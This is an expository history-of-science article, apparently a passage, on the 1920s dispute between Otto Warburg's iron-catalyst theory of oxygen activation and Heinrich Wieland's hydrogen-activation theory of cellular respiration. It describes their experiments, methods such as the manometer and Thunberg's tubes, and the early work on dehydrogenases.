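# The Warburg–Wieland dispute over cellular respiration, and how the respiratory chain resolved it

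## What problem were Warburg and Wieland trying to solve?

Cellular respiration is the process by which cells use oxygen to oxidize food, releasing energy, carbon dioxide and water. In the 1920s two German chemists, Otto Warburg and Heinrich Wieland, gave rival accounts of how it works. Warburg attributed it entirely to an iron catalyst that makes oxygen reactive, and Wieland to enzymes that loosen the hydrogen in food. Both had good experiments, but for about a decade neither persuaded the other. David Keilin, a biologist in Cambridge, and others after him resolved the dispute by finding further components that act between the food and the oxygen. Warburg's catalyst and Wieland's enzymes turned out to work at opposite ends of one series of steps, now called the respiratory chain.

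### Sugar and oxygen

A jar of glucose can stand open for years. Air is one-fifth oxygen, the sugar is in full contact with it, and nothing happens. Inside a working muscle the same sugar reacts with the same gas at 37 °C, in water, without a flame. The totals are those of an ordinary fire:

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂ → 6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O

Burning one mole of glucose (180 grams) releases about 2,800 kilojoules, enough to heat roughly eight litres of water from room temperature to boiling. A cell gets no more energy from the reaction than a flame does, but it releases the energy in small portions and keeps part of it for its own work.

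The reaction between sugar and oxygen releases a lot of energy, but it is hard to start. Chemists now have a fair idea why. The bonds in sugar are stable at body temperature, and the oxygen molecule has two unpaired electrons with the same spin, so it cannot easily accept a pair of electrons from another molecule. It has to take them one at a time, and the first is difficult to add. Neither Warburg nor Wieland could have explained it this way when they began, but they knew that both sugar and oxygen are slow to react. The cell might therefore be activating the oxygen, the sugar, or both, but the two men argued over which one it was.

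The overall equation for respiration can't decide between Warburg's and Wieland's theories because it shows only the starting materials and the end products. It doesn't show whether the oxygen we breathe in ends up in the carbon dioxide or in the water, or how many steps the process takes.

### What "oxidation" means

Part of the trouble was that chemists had more than one way to describe an oxidation. The oldest is gain of oxygen. Acetaldehyde, a small molecule that also turns up when yeast ferments sugar, becomes acetic acid, the acid of vinegar, by gaining one oxygen atom:

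CH₃CHO + ½ O₂ → CH₃COOH

A chemist can also describe the change as a loss of hydrogen. In water, acetaldehyde first picks up a water molecule and forms a hydrate. The hydrate then gives up two hydrogen atoms:

CH₃CHO + H₂O → CH₃CH(OH)₂

CH₃CH(OH)₂ → CH₃COOH + 2 H

Those two hydrogens must go to another substance, called the hydrogen acceptor. If the acceptor is oxygen, the product is water (2 H + ½ O₂ → H₂O). This replaces the water molecule used at the start, and the steps add up to the first equation.

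Finally there is loss of electrons. A hydrogen atom is a proton and an electron, so the same reaction can be written:

CH₃CHO + H₂O → CH₃COOH + 2 H⁺ + 2 e⁻

Loss of electrons is the most general description of oxidation, because it also covers cases where neither oxygen nor hydrogen is transferred. An iron atom that goes from the bivalent form, Fe²⁺, to the trivalent form, Fe³⁺, has lost an electron, and chemists say that it has been oxidized even if no oxygen was involved. Reduction is the reverse, a gain of electrons, and whenever one substance is oxidized, another is reduced.

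These descriptions predict the same quantities of each substance, so weighing the acetaldehyde and the acetic acid cannot decide between them. But they differ a good deal about what happens first. If gain of oxygen is the real event, the new oxygen atom in the acetic acid came from the air, and the question is how that oxygen became reactive enough to attack. If loss of hydrogen is the real event, the new atom came from water, and the oxygen of the air only carries the hydrogen off. Warburg treated the first process as basic to respiration, and Wieland the second. They were not arguing about the electron description, which would later accommodate both views. It was already available to them, since Warburg's own catalyst worked by iron changing its valency.

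### Catalysts, enzymes and inhibitors

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. It offers the reactants an easier route but does not change the energy released by the overall reaction. Because each catalyst molecule can act repeatedly, a very small amount may be enough. In his Nobel lecture, *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*, Warburg (1931) put the iron of the respiratory catalyst at about one gram in ten million grams of cell substance.

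Enzymes are the catalysts that living things make, and nearly all are proteins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cell Biology* (2019), the physiologist Wilhelm Kühne coined the word in 1877, from the Greek for "in yeast", to name whatever in yeast made sugar ferment. Louis Pasteur had maintained that only whole living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner destroyed the cells in a batch of yeast, added sugar to the juice in the hope of preserving it, and saw bubbles, because the juice was fermenting without any cells. After that, chemists could reasonably hope to study other processes of life outside the cell. The older word "ferment" stayed in use alongside "enzyme", and Warburg preferred it.

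An inhibitor slows or stops a catalyst. It is reversible if the catalyst works again once the inhibitor is gone, which shows that the inhibitor bound the catalyst without destroying it. The classic example is prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide), which Claude Bernard had found to stop respiration some fifty years before Warburg spoke. Warburg used such poisons to study the catalyst in intact, breathing cells, where it is far too scarce to isolate. A substance that inactivates a catalyst must react with it chemically, so one can infer what the catalyst is made of from the substances that block it. This method can establish that respiration needs the component the poison binds, but not that it needs nothing else.

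### From the lungs to the cells

Physiologists had to agree that food is burned in cells before they could ask which component of the cell burns it. Antoine Lavoisier showed in the late eighteenth century that combustion is the union of a fuel with oxygen, and *Combustion, Respiration and Intermittent Exercise* describes how he thought of respiration as slow combustion. He also found that a man uses more oxygen when he exercises. But according to Ferretti, Fagoni and colleagues (2022) in *A century of exercise physiology*, he believed that the combustion took place in the lungs and that the blood carried the heat away.

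According to a modified doctrine credited to Lagrange, blood took up oxygen in the lungs but formed carbonic acid only when it reached the capillaries. This doctrine rested on a claim that free oxygen had been found in arterial blood. *Analectic* (1831), a digest of medical news, reports that a French experimenter tested the claim by letting fresh blood from a dog's artery into a vacuum above mercury, and found no free oxygen. His result was wrong, because arterial blood is full of oxygen, though most of it is bound to haemoglobin. The physiologist Johannes Müller still thought the oxidation took place in the blood. So did Justus von Liebig, who attributed it to the blood's iron because he believed no other part of the body contained any. Warburg opened his lecture by rejecting this theory. He said that haemoglobin carries oxygen, while the iron that matters for respiration is in every cell.

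Eduard Pflüger's work at Bonn in the 1860s and 1870s settled where in the body respiration takes place. In his most famous demonstration, he replaced a frog's blood with salt solution. Rothschuh, in *Pflüger, Eduard Friedrich Wilhelm*, reports that the frog's gas exchange did not drop significantly, although it should have nearly stopped taking up oxygen if the blood did the burning. Pflüger also found that cell activity determines how much oxygen the animal uses, and that blood by itself respires rather little.

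### Oxygen, peroxides and the first theories

Researchers knew where the oxidation took place, but not how. Meyerhof, Ball and colleagues (1942) wrote in *A Symposium on Respiratory Enzymes* that nothing was known about the oxidative breakdown of sugar at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1914, Hammarsten's *A text-book of physiological chemistry* still said that little was known of how the organism manages such complete oxidations. Most of the theories that did exist started from the oxygen.

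Christian Friedrich Schönbein, the discoverer of ozone, had noticed that turpentine left in light and air gains the power to bleach indigo. He supposed that oxygen could exist in special active forms, and that the body used one of these. In *On the theory of fermentation and decay phenomena* (1858), the wine merchant and chemist Moritz Traube proposed a more mechanical explanation, in which certain ferments take up free oxygen, hold it loosely, pass it to another substance and are then ready to take up more. He was describing an oxidation catalyst some fifty years before Warburg began his work. The same paper describes a second kind of ferment, less often noticed, which draws the oxygen out of water while another substance takes up the hydrogen. This is still far from Wieland's theory, but it does involve the transfer of hydrogen.

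In 1878 the physiological chemist Felix Hoppe-Seyler proposed that hydrogen begins the process of oxidation, but only by activating oxygen. Keiser (1884) describes the work in *On the Existence of Active Oxygen*. Hoppe-Seyler charged strips of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen, with the gas and placed them in an indigo solution open to the air. The indigo was oxidized, turning yellow and eventually breaking down, even though hydrogen is normally a reducing agent. He thought that hydrogen pulls one atom off the oxygen molecule and leaves the other free and highly reactive. Eugen Baumann added that this free atom could turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, which ozone could not do.

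Traube answered Baumann by showing that the hydrogen joins the whole oxygen molecule, without splitting it, and makes hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂). Peroxide alone does not oxidize carbon monoxide, but when Traube left dilute peroxide in a flask with carbon monoxide and clean palladium foil for 22 hours, he got plenty of carbon dioxide. The metal and the peroxide together did what Baumann had attributed to free oxygen atoms. Keiser repeated the test with his teacher Ira Remsen, got the same result in a very short time, and concluded that there was no need to assume free atoms.

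For slow oxidation in general Traube wrote, in Hammarsten's rendering:

A + 2 H₂O + O₂ = A(OH)₂ + H₂O₂

where A is any substance that oxidizes readily. Read closely, this is a curious equation for a theory of activated oxygen. A gets its new oxygen from the water, and the oxygen of the air receives hydrogen. Both of the later theories could have claimed it as an ancestor.

In the 1890s, Carl Engler and Alexei Bach separately built on this to produce the theory that most chemists accepted when Warburg and Wieland were starting out. In their account, any slow oxidation first produces a peroxide, a compound with two oxygen atoms joined to each other, as in H₂O₂. Oxygen in this form reacts much more readily than oxygen gas. Some substances in the body, which Bach and Robert Chodat named oxygenases, pick up oxygen and turn into peroxides. Enzymes called peroxidases, which they first prepared from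 pumpkins and horseradish, pass the oxygen on to substances that would not react with air by themselves. Other enzymes, the catalases, break down any leftover peroxide before it does harm.

The scheme was tidy, but Hammarsten was not entirely convinced, because some oxidations were hard to explain by any combination of oxygenase and peroxidase. The role of metals was also unclear. Certain metal compounds could stand in for a peroxidase, and Gabriel Bertrand thought that plant enzymes owed their oxidizing power to manganese, but Bach had made active preparations with neither manganese nor iron in them. Minute amounts of iron salts could promote the oxidation of substances that already oxidize in air. Chemists were therefore already considering a role for iron well before the dispute of the 1920s, and had some evidence against it. But nobody had a reason to think that one particular metal compound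 was responsible for oxidation in every breathing cell.

### Crediting a function to a component

Warburg and Wieland each went on to make the kind of claim that philosophers of science call localization. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, describe localization as assigning responsibility for a function to a component of a system. It usually goes together with decomposition, the attempt to work out which smaller tasks make up the whole activity.

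Direct localization assigns a whole function to one component, as when someone says that the engine moves the car. Bechtel writes in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that scientists often begin this way. His example is the surgeon Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to a single area towards the front of the brain. Complex localization divides the function into subtasks and assigns each to a different component, as when someone gives the pistons one task, the gearbox another and the axle a third.

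To localize a function, in the sense used here, is to credit it to a component, whether or not anyone knows where in the cell the component sits. Biochemists of the period mostly did not know. They ground cells up and studied the reactions in the resulting soup, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and could therefore identify a reaction without tying it to any structure. Localization still requires evidence that something in the system performs the task. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), which applies the same philosophy to explaining artificial intelligence systems, makes this requirement explicit.

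Warburg and Wieland each attributed respiration to a single kind of catalyst. Warburg proposed that an iron-containing catalyst in the cell, which he called the Atmungsferment, or respiratory enzyme, activates oxygen, which then oxidizes the food. Wieland thought that enzymes activate the hydrogen in the food, and that ordinary oxygen then accepts this hydrogen, as any other suitable acceptor could.

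## Why did Warburg credit respiration to an iron catalyst that activates oxygen?

In 1908, at the zoological station in Naples, Warburg measured how much oxygen sea-urchin eggs use, because he wanted to know what happens chemically when an egg starts to divide. A few years later, he found that a trace of iron made broken eggs take up oxygen faster. He added experiments with charcoal in the early 1920s, and by 1924 he claimed that iron is the part of the respiratory enzyme that activates oxygen.

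### Sea-urchin eggs

Warburg (1908), in *Beobachtungen über die Oxydationsprozesse im Seeigelei*, gave practical reasons for choosing sea-urchin eggs. Most of the eggs that embryologists had studied contain so much yolk that it hides small early changes. A sea-urchin egg is mostly living substance and changes fast after fertilization, so a chemist can observe a lot of change in a small sample within a short time. He kept the eggs in stoppered flasks of sea water and measured chemically how much of the dissolved oxygen they had used.

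Fertilized eggs used six to seven times as much oxygen as unfertilized ones. In a follow-up, Warburg raised oxygen use even more, to about ten times the rate in sea water, by moving eggs into a saltier solution, where they did not divide. An egg could evidently use much more oxygen without dividing, so it made sense to study respiration as a chemical process in its own right and look for things that change its speed.

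Two years into the project, Warburg wrote that one can learn about physiological combustion by speeding up or slowing down oxidation only if the effect does not come through growth, development or some other function. He thought this was practically impossible to rule out in mammals. At the time he was testing narcotics, substances such as ether and the urethanes that reversibly reduce the activity of cells. Phenylurethane cut the eggs' respiration by 43 per cent in one trial and 55 per cent in another, but only at higher doses than narcosis requires.

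### How the manometer measures oxygen

Warburg's later work depended on a better instrument. According to Nickelsen's *Otto Warburg and the Turn to Manometry (1912–1925)* (2015), he started from a simple manometer that his father, the physicist Emil Warburg, had built to follow the formation of ozone. In March 1912 Otto Warburg saw a more refined version in Joseph Barcroft's laboratory in Cambridge, where physiologists used it to measure blood gases, and he adapted that version.

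A manometer is a U-shaped tube of liquid whose level shows the pressure of a gas. Warburg connected one to a small closed flask containing the breathing material and shook the flask in a water bath at constant temperature. The cells take oxygen out of the air in the flask and give off carbon dioxide, and the two changes would largely cancel. So he put potassium hydroxide solution in a separate little cup inside the flask, where it absorbs the carbon dioxide. Any fall in pressure is then due to the oxygen that the cells have used:

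oxygen used ≈ gas volume × (fall in pressure ÷ atmospheric pressure)

Warburg's flasks held about 11,000 cubic millimetres of gas, and one atmosphere supports a column of water about 10,300 millimetres high. A fall of one millimetre on the water manometer therefore meant a loss of about one cubic millimetre of oxygen, which made the readings easy to follow.

Warburg could also measure carbon dioxide, using three flasks. Suppose the first flask, which contains hydroxide, shows a fall of 20 millimetres. The second has no hydroxide, and at the end he tips in acid from a side arm to drive out the carbon dioxide still dissolved in the liquid. If this flask shows a net fall of only 2 millimetres, 18 millimetres' worth of carbon dioxide has come out. He tips acid into the third flask at the start to find how much carbon dioxide the liquid already held. If that was 3 millimetres' worth, the cells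 produced the other 15.

Nickelsen points out that Warburg's manometer, which he later used to study photosynthesis, measured gas about a thousand times more finely than that field's usual methods, which measured in millilitres. With it he could work on tiny samples for minutes at a time and leave the catalyst in the cell. Warburg said in 1928 that if a chemist finds a reaction specific to one component, "the rest of the cell is part of the test tube".

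### Respiration in broken cells

In 1913 Warburg reported that granules from broken liver cells, which included what biologists now call mitochondria, kept taking up oxygen. So did a watery liver extract passed through a Berkefeld filter, which is fine enough to hold back bacteria. Warburg concluded that at least part of respiration survives the death of the cell, as Buchner had shown for fermentation, but that much of it seems to stay with solid particles.

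The unfertilized sea-urchin egg was more convenient still. Warburg (1914), in *Zellstruktur und Oxydationsgeschwindigkeit nach Versuchen am Seeigelei*, reported that he could destroy most of the egg's structure without slowing its respiration. This left a reddish, rather sticky, granular fluid that he could measure with a pipette. The fluid lost its activity over some hours, but until then he could add substances to it directly, without wondering whether they had crossed the cell membrane.

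### Adding iron

Many substances change the respiration of whole eggs, but only a few of them made the fluid take up oxygen faster. Iron salt was one, and no other metal salt Warburg had tried did so. In *Über die Rolle des Eisens in der Atmung des Seeigeleis* (1914), he built his theory on this observation and several thousand measurements.

First he measured how much iron the eggs contained. He burned a sample to ash, dissolved the iron in acid, added thiocyanate, which turns red with iron, and compared the colour with solutions of known iron content. The method had an error of about 30 per cent. He used nitrogen as his measure of the amount of egg material, and found 0.02 to 0.03 milligrams of iron per 100 milligrams of nitrogen.

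Warburg then added iron to the fluid, in flasks that typically held 1.5 cubic centimetres of it, with 22 milligrams of nitrogen. At 23 °C, 0.008 milligrams of added iron raised the oxygen uptake over an hour by 72 per cent, and 0.017 milligrams raised it by 109 per cent. Much larger amounts raised it little further, and much smaller amounts had no effect. Warburg thought it highly remarkable that the effective amounts were of the same order as the amount of iron already in the egg.

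The amount of iron Warburg added to sea-urchin eggs was roughly comparable to the amount already there. By his own analysis, the material in a flask contained about 0.005 milligrams of iron, and he added one and a half to three times that amount. But his later work makes this similarity look less significant. The eggs contained about one gram of iron in 200,000 grams of material, far more than the one in ten million he later gave for the respiratory enzyme. If that later figure holds for sea-urchin eggs, only about a fiftieth of their iron could have belonged to the catalyst, so there was no particular reason for the total to match the amount he added.

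He had other evidence that the added iron was speeding up respiration itself. If he added it four or five hours later, when the fluid had nearly stopped respiring, the extra uptake fell from about 60 cubic millimetres to 16. He concluded that the iron passes oxygen to some substance that respiration consumes, and that by then little of it was left. He also tried ethylurethane, another narcotic:

| Ethylurethane added | Inhibition without added iron | Inhibition with added iron |
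|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 36% | 32% |
| 8.3% | 78% | 78% |

The match is good, and it would be surprising if two unrelated processes showed it.

If iron simply accelerated respiration, the extra oxygen uptake should be matched by extra carbon dioxide, but Warburg did not consistently find this. In one 13-minute run, iron raised oxygen uptake from 28 to 41 cubic millimetres, while carbon dioxide rose by only 7. Twice the two increases were nearly equal. More often, carbon dioxide rose about half as much as oxygen uptake, and in two experiments iron produced no extra carbon dioxide. Even when carbon dioxide increased, the effect faded within about 25 minutes of adding the iron.

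Some of the extra oxygen may well have gone into the egg's fats. Warburg showed in the same paper that iron greatly speeds up the oxidation of lecithin, a fatty substance plentiful in eggs. With a tenth of a milligram of iron, a lecithin emulsion took up 90 to 95 cubic millimetres of oxygen in six to eight hours and gave off no carbon dioxide. Without iron, it took up less than one cubic millimetre. The active part was linolenic acid, which also makes linseed oil harden in air. Warburg thought the reaction might be part of natural respiration, though to a modern reader it looks more like fat going rancid.

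He still had to show that the egg's own iron could act as a catalyst. He waited until a batch of the fluid had almost stopped respiring, then added linolenic acid. Over the next 100 minutes the mixture took up 88 cubic millimetres of oxygen, while the egg fluid alone took up 11 and the acid alone 14. Something in the egg was therefore doing what iron salt does. Warburg took it to be iron, the obvious candidate, though the experiment does not identify it.

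Warburg had found something similar in sea-urchin sperm with Otto Meyerhof, a physiologist who had often worked beside him in Naples. They reported in *Oxydation von Lecithin usw* that when they extracted the sperm with alcohol and ether and added iron salt, the extract took up oxygen as fast as the living sperm had. They needed a higher concentration of iron than sperm contain on average, but they replied, reasonably, that nobody knew the concentration where the reaction happens.

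Warburg proposed that iron catalyzes respiration in the egg, and that bivalent iron, either dissolved or on a surface, is the first substance to take up the oxygen. He admitted that he had not proved this. He wrote that one could still argue, if in a rather forced way, that added iron accelerates respiration although respiration itself does not depend on iron. But earlier suggestions about iron had lacked experimental support, and he had provided some.

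### Charcoal as a model of the cell

The war then interrupted the work, and Warburg served in a cavalry regiment until 1918. Dean Burk's *Warburg, Otto Heinrich* dates Warburg's next experiments on the problem to 1921–24. They dealt with iron at surfaces, narcotics and cyanide, and used a noncellular material instead of the egg.

Strongly heating dried blood leaves blood charcoal, which is mostly carbon, with some nitrogen and some of the iron from the haemoglobin. Warburg shook the powder in a solution of an amino acid, one of the building blocks of protein. An amino acid by itself is quite stable in air, but on the charcoal it took up oxygen at body temperature and broke down to carbon dioxide, ammonia and other products, much as it would in an animal. He could measure the oxygen uptake with the same manometer.

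The reaction happens on the surface of the charcoal, where amino acid molecules from the water stick, or adsorb, and meet the oxygen. If Warburg added a narcotic, its molecules also stuck to the charcoal, leaving less room for the amino acid, and the reaction slowed. The narcotic does not have to react with anything to do this, and when it is washed off, the amino acids can return. If this theory is right, narcotics that stick more readily to surfaces should be more effective, and Nickelsen reports that Warburg found this.

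This explained narcotics well, but it somewhat weakens the evidence from the urethane experiment of 1914. If urethanes slow any oxidation on a surface, two different surface reactions in the same fluid might both slow by 78 per cent. The match between the normal and the iron-driven uptake therefore shows that both probably depend on similar surfaces, but no longer that they are the same reaction.

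Charcoal made from pure sugar, which contains hardly any iron or nitrogen, was a poor catalyst for burning amino acids, but Warburg could make a nitrogen-containing charcoal much more active by adding iron. So a large surface was not enough; the iron mattered, and apparently so did the nitrogen around it. Warburg later said that the catalyst in cells also behaves like a compound in which iron is bound to nitrogen.

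### Why cyanide pointed to iron

Very small amounts of cyanide stopped both respiration and the oxidation of amino acids on charcoal. By contrast, Warburg had to add more than eight grams of ethylurethane per hundred grams of the egg fluid to cut its respiration by 78 per cent. Cyanide sticks poorly to charcoal and works at a tiny fraction of that dose, so it can't stop the oxidation by crowding the amino acids off the surface. Most of them are still there but are no longer oxidized. Most of the surface is therefore inactive, and the oxidation takes place at a few special spots that cyanide can inactivate.

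The simplest explanation is that those spots are iron atoms and that cyanide binds them. Cyanide is well known for binding heavy metals, particularly iron. Active charcoal contains iron, and adding iron makes a weak charcoal more active. The same explanation fits the cell, which also contains iron and in which narcotics also inhibit respiration in large doses and cyanide in small ones.

Warburg had already explained cyanide through iron in 1914, but the details changed. At that time he supposed that it combines with bivalent iron to form ferrocyanide, a stable compound that does not act as a catalyst. By the time of his Nobel lecture he held that it binds the trivalent form, by replacing a hydroxyl group:

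Fe–OH + HCN → Fe–CN + H₂O

At this point the iron has already lost an electron to oxygen and must regain one from the food. Attached cyanide prevents this, so the iron stays trivalent and takes no further part. In the biographical review *Warburg effect(s)*, Angela Otto (2016) calls the inhibition irreversible, but Warburg described it as reversible, which suits his argument better.

Cyanide poisoning was good but not conclusive evidence that respiration needs iron, because cyanide also binds copper and other metals and reacts with some organic compounds that contain no metal. Wieland would later explain the poisoning differently. But Warburg also had a working model whose activity depended on iron, and two very different kinds of inhibitor affected it as they affect cells. Together, this evidence made it reasonable to believe that respiration needs iron, and his experiments with carbon monoxide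 and light, from 1926 on, made that conclusion much harder to doubt.

### The claim of 1924

In 1924 Warburg stated the theory in the form that Wieland and others then argued about. Iron is the oxygen-transferring constituent of the respiratory enzyme. It works by alternating between two valencies:

bivalent iron + oxygen → trivalent iron

trivalent iron + food → bivalent iron + oxidized food

The iron returns to its original state and can repeat the cycle. Warburg regarded its change of valency as the catalysis itself, not as a side effect of some other catalytic power of the enzyme. According to Burk, he considered this the most original of all his discoveries.

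Robert Kohler (1973), in *The Background to Otto Warburg's Conception of the "Atmungsferment"*, found that Warburg first thought of this enzyme as a complex of iron and colloid rather than a particular protein. Colloids are the finely divided, jelly-like materials that many biochemists then thought made up the living cell. Warburg only gradually came to see the Atmungsferment as a specific protein containing haem, the ring-shaped iron compound also found in haemoglobin.

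Kohler traces Warburg's idea to the years around 1910. The chemist Franz Hofmeister had argued in 1901 that the cell does its chemistry with a large set of separate enzymes, and Buchner's success with yeast juice had encouraged this view. By 1910 many biochemists, including Warburg, had grown sceptical, and Kohler reads an early lecture Warburg gave in Heidelberg as an answer to Hofmeister. Warburg disliked what he called enzymology, and his work on narcotics had taught him to think about surfaces and structure. The younger biochemists of the 1930s took him as their model of a hard-headed chemist and mostly forgot where the idea had come from.

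This history helps make sense of the charcoal experiments. Charcoal is a natural stand-in for iron spread over a colloidal surface, though a strange one for a protein that fits one particular substance. The history may also help explain why Warburg expected so much from a single catalyst. Many different substances can settle on the same surface, and if the iron there can burn any of them, the cell does not need a separate enzyme for each kind of food.

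### Does iron burn the food by itself?

Experiments with cyanide, or any other inhibitor, could not show whether iron was the only catalyst involved or whether the oxidized iron reacted directly with the cell's fuel. This was the weak part of Warburg's theory. To settle it, he would have had to show that ordinary cell fuel burns at a reasonable speed when mixed with iron and oxygen.

He had tried something close to this in 1914, with mixed results. Iron salt accelerated the oxidation of lecithin, linolenic acid, tartaric acid, aldehydes and a few other compounds. It had no noticeable effect on a much longer list that included oleic acid, pyruvic acid, gluconic acid, nucleic acid and protein. Most of the substances that did react were easy to oxidize, since they also oxidize slowly in air without iron. The charcoal experiments extended the list to amino acids, but they did not show that the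 catalyst would work on everything a cell burns.

Tartaric acid was the exception among the easy cases because it hardly reacts with air alone. With bivalent iron it took up oxygen quickly, but then the reaction slowed down. Warburg could restart it by adding fresh bivalent iron, while trivalent iron had no effect. Oxygen was converting the iron to the trivalent form, which is the first half of the cycle in the later theory. The tartaric acid, as the fuel, had to complete the cycle by converting the iron back, but it could not convert all of it.

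Seventeen years later, Warburg still had the same difficulty. He told his audience in Stockholm that the oxidation of the iron posed no problem, and that he could imitate it in a test tube with pure substances. But he could get the cell's fuel to reduce trivalent iron only by adding another enzyme, of unknown composition, which first made the fuel reactive. He concluded that the cell must activate its fuel before the iron can oxidize it, and acknowledged that this corresponded to the hydrogen activation Wieland had proposed.

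## Why did Wieland credit respiration to enzymes that activate hydrogen?

Heinrich Wieland, an organic chemist in Munich who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on bile acids, took up biological oxidation in 1911 because he could not believe that it begins with the activation of oxygen. In a later account, quoted in Witkop's *Remembering Heinrich Wieland (1877-1957)*, he said that if a biological oxidation could run with some other substance in place of oxygen, this would prove that oxidation is a removal of hydrogen. "Prove" is a bit strong, because success would show that cells can oxidize food in this way, but not that they do so when they have oxygen. It was still a good test, because a theory that starts from activated oxygen gives no obvious reason to expect any oxidation without it.

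### Palladium without oxygen

Wieland began with a metal. Chemists already used finely divided palladium, a black powder, to add hydrogen to organic compounds. A catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so a metal that helps to add hydrogen should also help to remove it. In experiments of 1912 and 1913, Wieland found that palladium does this with no oxygen present. Ethyl alcohol, for example, loses two hydrogen atoms and becomes acetaldehyde:

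CH₃CH₂OH → CH₃CHO + 2 H

Palladium absorbs much of the hydrogen, but the reaction stops once the metal is full. If the mixture also contains a hydrogen acceptor, such as the dye methylene blue, the acceptor keeps removing hydrogen from the metal, so a small amount of palladium can keep the reaction going.

Wieland also returned to the reaction that Traube had used against Baumann, in which carbon monoxide turns into carbon dioxide on palladium. It looks like a plain gain of oxygen, since carbon monoxide has no hydrogen to lose. Wieland (1912), in *Combustion of Carbon Monoxide*, argued that the extra oxygen comes from water:

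CO + H₂O → HCOOH

HCOOH → CO₂ + H₂

The intermediate is formic acid. Oxygen from the air enters only afterwards, when it combines with the hydrogen to form water. To show that formic acid forms, Wieland directed a carbon monoxide flame onto ice, neutralized the meltwater, filtered it and tested it with silver nitrate. The test makes his first step more plausible, though conditions in a flame are very different from those in a flask of palladium at room temperature. Other chemists later questioned how free of oxygen his palladium had been.

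### How an aldehyde gains oxygen from water

Wieland used the same idea to explain how an aldehyde such as acetaldehyde becomes an acid by way of its hydrate.

In acetaldehyde, one carbon atom holds a hydrogen atom and, by a double bond, an oxygen atom. When the aldehyde dissolves, water adds to this double bond. The OH of the water goes to the carbon and the remaining hydrogen goes to the oxygen, which gives the hydrate, CH₃CH(OH)₂. The catalyst then removes two hydrogen atoms from the hydrate, one from the carbon and one from an OH group. The oxygen of that group forms a new double bond with the carbon, and the result is acetic acid. If A stands for the acceptor that takes up the hydrogen, the steps add up to:

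CH₃CHO + H₂O + A → CH₃COOH + AH₂

The acid has one more oxygen atom than the aldehyde, but no oxygen gas appears in the equation. The hydrate already contains both of the oxygen atoms that end up in the acid, so the catalyst only has to remove hydrogen. A completely dry aldehyde should therefore not react this way, because it can't form the hydrate.

Aldehydes don't always take this route. Some form peroxides in air, much as Engler and Bach had described. But Wieland had shown that an extra oxygen atom in the product doesn't prove that oxygen gas attacked the starting material.

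### Vinegar bacteria and milk

Acetic acid bacteria, which turn wine into vinegar, take alcohol all the way to acetic acid. Put together, the removal of hydrogen from the alcohol and then from the aldehyde hydrate gives:

CH₃CH₂OH + H₂O → CH₃COOH + 4 H

The bacteria normally need air to turn alcohol into acetic acid. According to the account that Witkop quotes, Wieland's laboratory excluded oxygen completely in 1912 and gave the bacteria methylene blue instead. They still made the acid, and the dye lost its colour as the acid formed. Each molecule of methylene blue becomes colourless by taking up two hydrogen atoms. The bacteria remove four hydrogen atoms for each molecule of acetic acid they make, so they need two molecules of dye.

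This was much better evidence than the palladium experiments because it came from a living organism carrying out an oxidation it normally performs. The bacteria did not need activated oxygen to oxidize the alcohol.

Wieland's other favourite material was an enzyme in cow's milk, named after the chemist Franz Schardinger. Fresh milk with a little aldehyde in it bleaches methylene blue, but boiled milk does not. Wieland proposed that the enzyme moves hydrogen from the aldehyde, which becomes an acid, to the dye. In air, oxygen can take the place of the dye. Here one enzyme both oxidizes the aldehyde and reduces the dye, although chemists had tended to treat oxidizing and reducing enzymes as different things.

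Wieland believed that the milk enzyme contained no metal, which would have made it a counterexample to any theory that gave iron the primary role. Witkop notes that it turned out to contain both iron and molybdenum. However, the iron is not in a haem, and the enzyme is not Warburg's oxygen catalyst, so the discovery does little to support Warburg's theory. It mainly shows how hard it was to determine an enzyme's composition with the methods of the time.

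### Thunberg's tubes

In 1914, Hammarsten still reported that some reductions in tissues are not caused by enzymes. A dye that fades in minced muscle is therefore weak evidence for an enzyme unless one knows where the hydrogen came from. Torsten Thunberg, a physiologist in Lund, tested for the source by taking muscle that had lost its own fuel and adding back one substance at a time. The Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi later credited the close study of these reactions in animal tissue to Thunberg and his technique.

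Thunberg (1933) describes a late version of the method in *Knowledge of the specificity of dehydrogenases*. He washed 100 grams of minced horse meat with a weak solution of salt and boric acid until it turned white. Washing removed substances that might themselves have bleached the dye, and the boric acid kept down bacteria, which had made some earlier results erratic. He then ground the meat in a phosphate solution, let it stand, spun it in a centrifuge and kept the cloudy liquid at the top.

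He put half a cubic centimetre of this liquid in each tube, with some methylene blue and the substance he was testing. He pumped out the air, because oxygen turns the colourless dye blue again, and put the tubes in a water bath at 35 °C. Then he timed how long the blue took to disappear. It took 3 minutes with succinic acid, a small acid that occurs in muscle, and 15 or 16 minutes with methylsuccinic acid, which has one extra carbon atom. Tubes with neither acid were still blue after an hour.

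When succinic acid loses two hydrogen atoms, it becomes fumaric acid:

HOOC–CH₂–CH₂–COOH → HOOC–CH=CH–COOH + 2 H

This case is even clearer than that of the aldehyde because both acids have four oxygen atoms, so there is no extra oxygen to explain.

Each tube contained only about ten millionths of a gram of dye, enough to take hydrogen from roughly one in three hundred of the succinic acid molecules. Thunberg could therefore detect a reaction that used up very little acid, but it also made very little product. He inferred what methylsuccinic acid had turned into without isolating the product. A small impurity could also have misled him there, since 0.3% succinic acid would have supplied enough hydrogen to bleach the dye.

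### Why there had to be many dehydrogenases

Thunberg named these enzymes dehydrogenases in papers of 1916, 1917 and 1920, though he credited their discovery to Wieland. By 1917 he had tested the muscle enzyme on about fifty organic acids and other substances besides succinic acid. It acted only on methylsuccinic acid, and less well than on succinic acid.

Thunberg later had three more relatives of succinic acid made, with two small carbon groups attached instead of one. In nearly every tube the dye was still blue after two or three hours, whereas a solution of succinic acid 25 times weaker bleached it in about 8 minutes. He pointed out that the enzyme might still act on some substance that had not been tested.

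Living things oxidize many substances that this enzyme does not act on, so they must have other enzymes that do. More direct evidence came from bacteria described by Meyerhof and colleagues. After special treatment and washing, the bacteria could no longer oxidize sugar but could still oxidize lactic acid, which would be hard to explain if one catalyst carried out every oxidation. Schott's 1933 Caltech thesis also cites work in which the enzymes for different substances seemed to differ in how easily they broke down.

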